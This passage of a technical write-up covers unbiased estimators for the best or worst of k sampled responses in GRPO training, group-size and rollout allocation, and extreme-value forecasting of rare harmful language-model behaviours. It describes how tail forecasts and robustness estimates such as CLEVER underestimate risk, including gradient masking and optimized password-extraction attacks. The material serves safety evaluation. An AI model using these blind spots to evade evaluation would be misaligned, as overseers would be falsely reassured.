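Ties reduce the divergence. In the five-response example, the same response often appears twice in a group, so the best of four by proxy reward diverges from the policy by 0.53 nats rather than the 0.64 given by the formula. Long texts rarely repeat, so the formula is close for them unless the scorer gives many texts the same score.

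How much higher the best score will be depends on the tail of the score distribution, so the divergence doesn't indicate it. That is why the maximum of 1,000 draws was barely higher than the maximum of 16 under the even spread, but eight times as high under the heavy tail.

### A target that a group can estimate

Sixteen responses are too few to estimate the true maximum reliably, but they are enough to estimate the average maximum of $k$ responses, where $k$ is smaller than 16. For a harm score, this is the average harm of the worst response when the model answers the same prompt $k$ times.

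The trainer draws $n \ge k$ responses, finds the maximum score in every subset of size $k$, and averages these maxima. Each subset, chosen without looking at the scores, is a set of $k$ independent draws from the policy. Its maximum is therefore correct on average, and so is the average over all subsets.

Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 5, and $k = 2$. The six pairs have maxima of 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and 5, which add up to 20, so the estimate is 20/6, or 3.33.

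Listing the subsets soon becomes impractical, but the trainer can count them instead. Sort the scores so that $g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_n$. The $i$-th score is the maximum of a subset if the other $k-1$ members come from the $i-1$ scores below it, so the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i.$$

For the four scores, this gives $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 5)/6$, which is 3.33 again. With $k = 1$ the estimate is the mean, 2. With $k = 3$ it is 4.25, and with $k = 4$ it is the highest sampled score, 5.

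If low scores are bad, the trainer needs the average minimum. The same six pairs have minima of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. In the formula, $\binom{n-i}{k-1}$ replaces $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$, and the sum runs from $i = 1$ to $n-k+1$.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, explain why $n$ can't be smaller than $k$. If each answer is either right, with probability $p$, or wrong, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, called pass@$k$, is $1-(1-p)^k$. This is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $p$, but the average of anything calculated from $n$ answers is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. So no formula applied to 16 answers can give the correct pass@17 on average for every $p$.

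Raising $k$ doesn't provide more information about rare responses. If 1% of responses fail and the trainer draws 16 responses, the estimated chance of seeing a failure in $k$ uses has a standard deviation of about 2.4 or 2.5 times its true value, whether $k$ is 1, 8 or 16. The estimate is zero for every $k$ in the 85% of groups that contain no failures.

### Why drawing from the sample with replacement gives too low an answer

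A simpler method treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution. It draws $k$ scores from the sample with replacement and averages the maximum. With the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5 and $k = 2$, the 16 equally likely ordered pairs have an average maximum of 3.00 instead of 3.33.

The shortfall comes from pairs that contain the same response twice. These make up 4 of the 16 pairs, and their maxima average 2, the sample mean. The maxima of the other 12 pairs average 3.33. The problem is larger when $k$ is close to $n$. If the trainer redraws 16 scores with replacement from a group of 16, the group's highest score is missing 36% of the time.

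Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is never above the all-subsets estimate, and is therefore too low on average unless $k = 1$ or all the scores are equal. They were studying how researchers report the best result expected from a given number of training runs. In one simulation with 25 runs per model, the downward bias made the worse of two text classifiers look like the better one.

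Confidence intervals built by redrawing from the sample were also unreliable. In simulations with 50 runs, 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The redrawn samples never contain a score above the highest one observed, so they can't reflect uncertainty about higher scores.

### From an estimate to a training signal

To train on the expected maximum, the trainer needs its gradient. If $M$ is the highest score among $k$ responses, then

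$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}\Big[M \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_i)\Big].$$

Taken literally, this multiplies the gradient of every response in the set by the same $M$, so a response scoring 0 gets as much credit as one scoring 5 in the same set. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this hitchhiking in *RSPO*. The undeserved credit averages out over many sets, but it makes each update noisier.

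The trainer can remove much of this noise by subtracting the highest score among the other $k-1$ responses. That score doesn't depend on response $i$, so the average gradient stays the same. The difference is how much response $i$ raises the set's maximum, which is zero unless response $i$ has the highest score.

Walder and Karkhanis average this gain over all subsets that contain the response. In the example, the response scoring 5 raises the maximum by 5, 4 or 3 depending on its partner, so its average gain is 4. The response scoring 2 raises the maximum by 2 or 1 when paired with a lower-scoring response and by 0 when paired with the 5, so its average gain is 1.

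These gains are never negative, so their average within a group is usually above zero, which adds variance. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, correct this with MaxPO. Its signal for a response is the average maximum of the subsets that contain the response, minus the average maximum of the subsets that don't. These signals always sum to zero within a group.

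| Score | Training on the mean | Average gain, best of 2 | MaxPO, best of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.67 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 1 | −1.33 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

The table leaves out a constant factor, and its column for the mean uses each score minus the average of the other three. Under MaxPO, scoring 0 is no worse than scoring 1, because neither can be the maximum of a pair unless it is paired with the other.

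Walder and Karkhanis tested their method with 16 responses per prompt. The largest effect was on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that the models could rarely solve. With ordinary training, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solved 12% of the puzzles at least once during training. With $k = 8$ it solved 84%, and its single-attempt accuracy on held-out puzzles rose from 2% to 27%.

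An earlier method that always sets $k = n$, and so trains on the sampled maximum, solved only 22% of the training puzzles. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this result to noise, since a group of 16 has one subset of size 16 but 12,870 of size 8. But the methods being compared also use different values of $k$, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

On ordinary mathematics problems, training the same model with $k = 8$ raised its success rate over 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%. Starting with $k = 8$ and switching to $k = 1$ partway through training avoided this drop in single-attempt accuracy.

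Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with Walder and Karkhanis's method on two models, using $k = 2$. By the end of training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO. MaxPO's success rate over 256 attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Plain GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts. MaxPO needs at least $k+1$ responses because some subsets of $k$ responses must leave out the response being scored.

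GRPO reuses each group for several updates and corrects for this with importance weights. Correcting a subset's maximum requires multiplying the weights of all $k$ members, and summing these products over every subset is too slow. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) replaces each product with 1 plus the sum of the weights' differences from 1. For weights of 1.1 and 1.2, this gives 1.30 instead of 1.32. The approximation gets worse as $k$ grows. For eight weights of 1.1, it gives 1.8 instead of 2.14.

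They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with eight responses per prompt and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. On four of five benchmarks, their method had the highest average score for the best of 128 attempts, leading the next-best method by at most 3.7 percentage points. On two of the benchmarks, every other trained model did worse than the untrained one, so part of their method's advantage came from not losing good answers that the model could already produce.

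### Training against the worst of k

These methods all train for the best of $k$. They suit mathematics and coding, where a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. A safety team is concerned with the worst of $k$, because users see every response and one bad answer can do harm.

The same estimators work for the worst of $k$ if the trainer negates the scores before the calculation and negates the result afterwards. MaxPO's signals for the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5 then become −1.33, 0, +0.67 and +0.67. The response scoring 5 gets no more credit than the one scoring 2, because both give the same minimum when paired with the 0 or the 1.

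CVaR, which Liu, Wu and colleagues used in their risk-conditioned fine-tuning, is closely related to the expected worst of k. CVaR at 5% averages only the worst 5% of responses, whereas the expected worst of 20 puts 64% of its weight on those responses and the rest on better ones. The expected worst of 20 has the advantage that it can be estimated without bias from a group of 20 or more responses.

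With pass-or-fail scores, training against the worst of $k$ achieves little. If a fraction $f$ of responses fail, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ uses is $1-(1-f)^k$, and its slope with respect to $f$ is

$$k(1-f)^{k-1}.$$

Zhang, Gao and colleagues derive the same expression for successes. With $k = 8$, the slope is 7.9 when 0.1% of responses fail and 7.5 when 1% do. For rare failures the objective is therefore nearly eight times the average failure rate, and training on it is like training on the average with a larger step size. When half the responses fail, the slope is only 0.06. The prompts on which the model fails most often would therefore contribute very little to training, because eight responses would almost certainly include a failure even after a modest improvement.

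Graded scores make the objective more useful because it can then distinguish mild failures from severe ones. A trainer could, for instance, replace DRRO's maximum with the expected maximum of $k$ uncovered rewards. In the five-response example with $\delta = 1$, this expected maximum is 1.08 for $k = 4$ and 1.65 for $k = 16$, while the true maximum is 2.99. The trainer would have an unbiased estimate, but of a less demanding target. They would also have to hold the sampling probabilities fixed when taking the gradient, as with the policy-weighted log-sum-exp.

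### Whether larger groups improve training

*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what GRPO gains from additional responses by comparing the gradients those responses produce. It varied the group size from 2 to 256 and used two measures. The first is roughly the number of distinct directions among the gradients. For example, its value is 2 for four gradients of equal length if two point in one direction and the other two point in a single direction at right angles to it. The second compares the length of the combined update with the lengths of the individual gradients, so it falls when the gradients cancel each other out.

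The number of distinct gradient directions grew more slowly than the group size and levelled off, while cancellation increased. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so any component that all the gradients share disappears from the update. More responses help only if their gradients differ in ways that don't cancel out.

Accuracy also showed diminishing returns as groups grew. Chang and colleagues kept the total number of responses fixed, so larger groups presumably meant fewer prompts, which could explain part of the effect. Their method, SALT, reweights the responses to reduce cancellation. It improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average, with larger gains in larger groups, and increased training time by about 8%.

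Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, report GRPO results at several group sizes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the peak average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 41.3% for groups of 16 and 44.0% for groups of 128. Reaching the peak took 2 million responses with groups of 16 and 16 million with groups of 128. With an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 raised the peak only from 47.1% to 47.3% and took 2.5 times as many responses.

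This evidence concerns average accuracy on problems with a right answer. Many responses to such a problem follow similar reasoning, so we would expect their gradients to overlap. The carpet answer that recommends a poisonous mixture could have a very different gradient, and an average over typical responses would not show its value.

### Giving some prompts more responses than others

Since extra responses help some prompts more than others, a trainer can divide the budget unevenly. Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, first samples a small pilot group of responses for each prompt. With a full group size of 64, the pilot has 16 responses, and a prompt gets the other 48 only if between 12.5% and 75% of the pilot answers were correct. The method favors these prompts because GRPO's gradient tends to be largest when about half the answers are correct.

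GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy targets at group sizes of 64 and 128. At a group size of 16, the ratio was only about 1 to 1.4, because a pilot of eight responses uses a large part of the budget and gives only a rough estimate.

In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) present a method that chooses, after every response, which prompt should get the next one. They found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least eight attempts to get a correct answer on more than 28% of the training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Giving every question four or eight responses wastes some on easy questions and often produces no correct answer to the hard ones. Their method improved GRPO training across several models and datasets with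 the same total budget.

Neither method suits a worst-case term without changes. Pilot-Commit removes a prompt from later rounds if every pilot answer is correct. A pilot of 16 answers would usually miss a dangerous behavior that appears in 1% of answers, so the trainer would drop a prompt that still needs attention. A safety version would have to keep sampling prompts whose failures haven't appeared yet.

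Choosing the group size based on the scores biases the estimates. Suppose half of a policy's responses fail, and the trainer draws one response, then a second only if the first was safe. The observed failure rate is 1 in half the cases, 0.5 in a quarter and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.625 instead of 0.5. A trainer can avoid this by using one set of responses to choose the group size and a fresh set to calculate the estimate.

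### When a worst-case term justifies a larger group

Larger groups help most when a failure is rare enough that a small group usually misses it but common enough that a larger group of practical size usually includes it. If the failing responses have a combined probability of 1%, at least one appears in 15% of groups of 16 and in 92% of groups of 256. In the five-response example, increasing the group size from 16 to 256 raises the average sampled maximum of the uncovered reward from 1.65 to 2.91, close to the true maximum of 2.99. If the combined probability is one in a million, even a group of 4,096 will miss the failure more than 99% of the time.

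A trainer can check for this before using larger groups in every update. They could draw 256 responses once for each of a few hundred prompts and calculate the expected maximum for each $k$ from 1 to 256. If the curve is still rising well beyond $k = 16$, larger groups would find higher scores than a group of 16 does. If the curve is flat, larger groups up to 256 would add little, but even larger ones might still find higher scores. The carpet scores could produce a flat curve even though an answer scoring 40 exists.

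The case for the larger group also depends on it using less compute than the alternatives. If an altered model produces the failure 16 times as often as the policy does, 16 draws from it are about as likely to include the failure as 256 draws from the policy. The altered model takes work to build and its samples need importance weights, but it could use much less compute over a long training run.

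Larger groups carry a further risk for DRRO. The response with the largest uncovered reward usually has a very high proxy reward, and in a larger group this reward is more likely to be a proxy error. Rewarding the response could then increase the over-optimization that DRRO is meant to prevent, even though the estimate of the maximum has improved. The trainer can check this by comparing the responses selected from groups of 16 and groups of 256. If those from the larger groups have higher proxy rewards but lower gold rewards, a larger group is likely to make training worse.

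## Extrapolating to extremes that were never sampled

Larger groups and altered models help only if a bad response eventually appears in a sample. A trainer can also try to predict scores higher than any in the sample by measuring how quickly scores become rare near the top and assuming the pattern continues. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind such predictions, describes which patterns to expect.

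### Three kinds of tail

Suppose a trainer draws many large samples and records the highest score in each. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the samples grow, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem guarantees that the shape belongs to one of three families. The three invented scorers from earlier illustrate one family each.

| Family | Upper tail | Effect of ten times as many draws | Example |
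|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls roughly exponentially | The maximum rises by a roughly constant amount | Normal |
| Fréchet | Falls as a power of the score | The maximum is multiplied by a constant | Heavy tail |
| Reverse Weibull | Ends at a finite limit | The gap to the limit shrinks by a constant factor | Even spread |

The theorem's condition can fail, for instance when a scorer gives only whole numbers. Where it holds, one formula covers all three tails. Among responses that score above a high threshold $u$, the share that exceed it by more than $x$ is approximately

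$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out the high scores are. The shape $\xi$ is positive for a Fréchet tail and negative for a reverse Weibull tail. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$, the Gumbel case.

### A small change in shape, a large change in the answer

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled responses score above 2, and a fit to those 100 scores gives $\sigma = 0.5$. The trainer wants the score that one response in a million exceeds. Since a tenth of responses score above 2, this is the score that one in 100,000 of those exceeds:

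$$2 + \frac{0.5}{\xi}\left(100{,}000^{\,\xi} - 1\right).$$

| Share of responses above the score | $\xi = -0.2$ | $\xi = 0$ | $\xi = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 1 in a million | 4.3 | 7.8 | 24.5 |

The three curves start close together, where the trainer has plenty of data, and spread far apart once the data runs out. With 100 scores above the threshold, the usual fit estimates $\xi$ with a standard error of about 0.1, so a 95% interval around zero includes the values of $\xi$ in all three columns. Refitting the scale for each shape narrows the range of answers only a little, to between about 4.7 and 20.

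### CLEVER and the largest gradient

An early application to neural networks tried to estimate a maximum directly. Small changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to find a size below which no change can do so. Suppose the classifier scores the right class 2 points above a rival. If the gradient of that margin is never longer than 10 near the image, any change that lets the rival win must have a size of at least 2/10, or 0.2. The longest gradient is hard to find because it is a maximum over every point near the image.

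CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, samples 500 batches of 1,024 nearby points and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima and uses the curve's upper limit as its estimate of the true maximum. Weng and colleagues chose this family because the gradients are bounded, although some bounded quantities have Gumbel-type maxima instead. A statistical test rarely rejected the fit, but such a test checks the curve only where there are data, and the upper limit lies beyond them.

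Successful attacks provided a partial check, because a CLEVER score is wrong if an attack fools the classifier with a change smaller than the score. With one strong attack, this happened for at most 4% of images on two large networks but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3, usually by a small margin.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It is an easily fooled classifier whose inputs are first rounded to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounding makes the output change only in jumps, with zero gradient between them. The sampled gradients are therefore almost certain to all be zero, and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps satisfies CLEVER's assumption of continuity, but random points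 still almost never land on a ramp, and the user gets no warning that the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed CLEVER for people who can inspect the network and so can ignore the rounding step when calculating gradients. With this change, adding rounding or image compression to a large network no longer raised its CLEVER score. This deals with the staircase, but only because the user knows it is there. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knew about the problem might be able to remove it. The reply includes no method for detecting an unknown narrow region with steep gradients.

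Two years later, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compared CLEVER with exact maxima, which a slow algorithm can find for small networks. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of the longest gradient was 37% too low on average, and the plain sampled maximum was 42% too low. On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER was 28% too high and the sampled maximum 33% too low. Extrapolation removed little of the error in the first case and made the estimate too high in the second, so a user couldn't correct CLEVER's estimates with a fixed safety margin. Underestimates are dangerous because they exaggerate the supposedly safe distance, which becomes 59% too large when the estimate is 37% too low. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation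 for every such network.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sample queries (prompts) and forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be. This is an easier target than the overall maximum. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution when events are rare enough. Forecasts of the worst query are meant to fill that gap.

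Elicitation probability measures a query's danger as the chance that a response to it shows a given behavior. A query that gets a harmful answer 3 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0003. This number is informative even when every sampled answer is a refusal. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling.

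They focus on the highest elicitation probability because much of the risk often comes from a few queries, and for the most serious harms a single failure could be catastrophic. The forecast works as follows:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries exceeds each one.
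4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the worst of $n$ queries.

On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again at each step, to 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. If the second measurement had been $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.3%.

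The straight line assumes a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls during its initial training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the experiments have to test it.

The experiments used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. The main forecasts start from 100 to 1,000 queries and predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so typical queries influence it far more. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

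| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

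In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities from sampled responses and counted any response with a key term as harmful. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Assuming that the test set's highest probability would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47. The probabilities in this test were much larger, and since none can exceed 1, there was less room for error.

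These results don't carry over directly to a training group. Each of Jones and colleagues' data points is a query, and its elicitation probability covers all the responses the model could give. A training group contains 16 responses to one query, so at best it provides a rough estimate of one elicitation probability, a single point on their graph. A trainer could instead fit a tail to the 16 harm scores, but that would forecast rare responses to that one query, which these experiments don't test.

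### Unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues also forecast risk for queries they had not tested, using the harm probabilities they had estimated by importance sampling. They pooled their 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 queries in all, and split them at random. The 30% in the evaluation set served to predict the other 70%. If a share $F(t)$ of evaluation queries have a harm probability of at most $t$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $t$ is

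$$1 - F(t)^n.$$

The predictions closely matched the results on the held-out queries.

This is good evidence that the estimated probabilities are useful, but it doesn't test extrapolation. Angell and colleagues refer to extreme value theory but use the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail. For any $t$ above the highest evaluation estimate, $F(t)$ is therefore 1, and the forecast is zero no matter how many queries follow.

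The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request fell into the held-out set is $0.7^{25}$, about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every held-out query therefore had a paraphrase in the evaluation set. Holding out all the paraphrases of some requests would test whether the forecast also works for new requests.

### When the tail doesn't continue

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They computed the risk score from the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders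 of magnitude too low.

Such errors can occur because the sample lacks one kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized by an algorithm. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The carpet answers have the same problem.

A sample may also not reach far enough into the tail to show its final shape. Even the tail of a normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel family, keeps getting steeper. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through those points, with probability on a log scale, predicts 5.38 for one in a million, but the true value is 4.75. With a tail heavier than exponential, the forecast would be too low. Telling these cases apart can take a large sample. *Catastrophic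 Goodhart* (2024) drew 30,000 random token sequences to examine whether reward models' scores were heavy-tailed, and added a deliberate search for high scores because sampling explores the extreme tail inefficiently.

Noise adds a further error. Schwarzer and Niekum show that even when the tail is perfectly exponential, a line through ten points tends to give too high a forecast. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low.

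Training causes a different problem because it changes the tail during measurement. Schwarzer and Niekum used this effect to train models with more predictable tails. In the password test, their method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. An early version without safeguards also made the forecast more accurate, but it made the model more dangerous, raising the highest leak probability from 0.11 to over 0.5. If fine-tuning can change the tail this much, a curve fitted at one stage of GRPO training may be badly wrong a few hundred updates later.

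### Whether 16 responses are enough

Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with scale $\sigma$, the ideal case for fitting a straight line to the tail. If the trainer treats the top tenth of scores as the tail, as Jones and colleagues in effect do with 100 queries, a group of 16 provides only one or two points. The slope of a line through the top two depends only on the gap between them, which is between $0.05\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ in nine groups out of ten. Extending the line to one response in a million therefore gives a forecast between $0.8\sigma$ and $47\sigma$ above the highest sampled score, whereas the correct figure is about $10\sigma$ on average.

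Using all 16 scores reduces the error in $\sigma$ to about 25%, but only if the trainer already knows that the distribution is exponential. If they also have to estimate the shape parameter $\xi$, its standard error is about 0.25 at best. The plausible values of $\xi$ then run from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the score exceeded by one response in a million could be anywhere from $3\sigma$ to $1{,}000\sigma$.

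To forecast the extremes, a trainer could freeze the policy at a checkpoint, draw several thousand responses to each of a few prompts, and fit the tail using part of each sample. The remaining responses would show whether the forecast holds out to the extremes they contain. Pooling the groups of responses drawn for many prompts during training would provide as much data without extra sampling, but it assumes that all the prompts have tails of the same shape and that the policy barely changes between updates.

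Even a good forecast would be of limited use to DRRO. The response with the largest uncovered reward may have a probability of $e^{-64}$ or less, so the forecast would have to extrapolate to responses far rarer than one in a million. The forecast could improve the estimate of the worst-case regret, but it wouldn't help compute DRRO's gradient. The gradient depends on which response gets the bonus, and an extrapolated score doesn't belong to any response.
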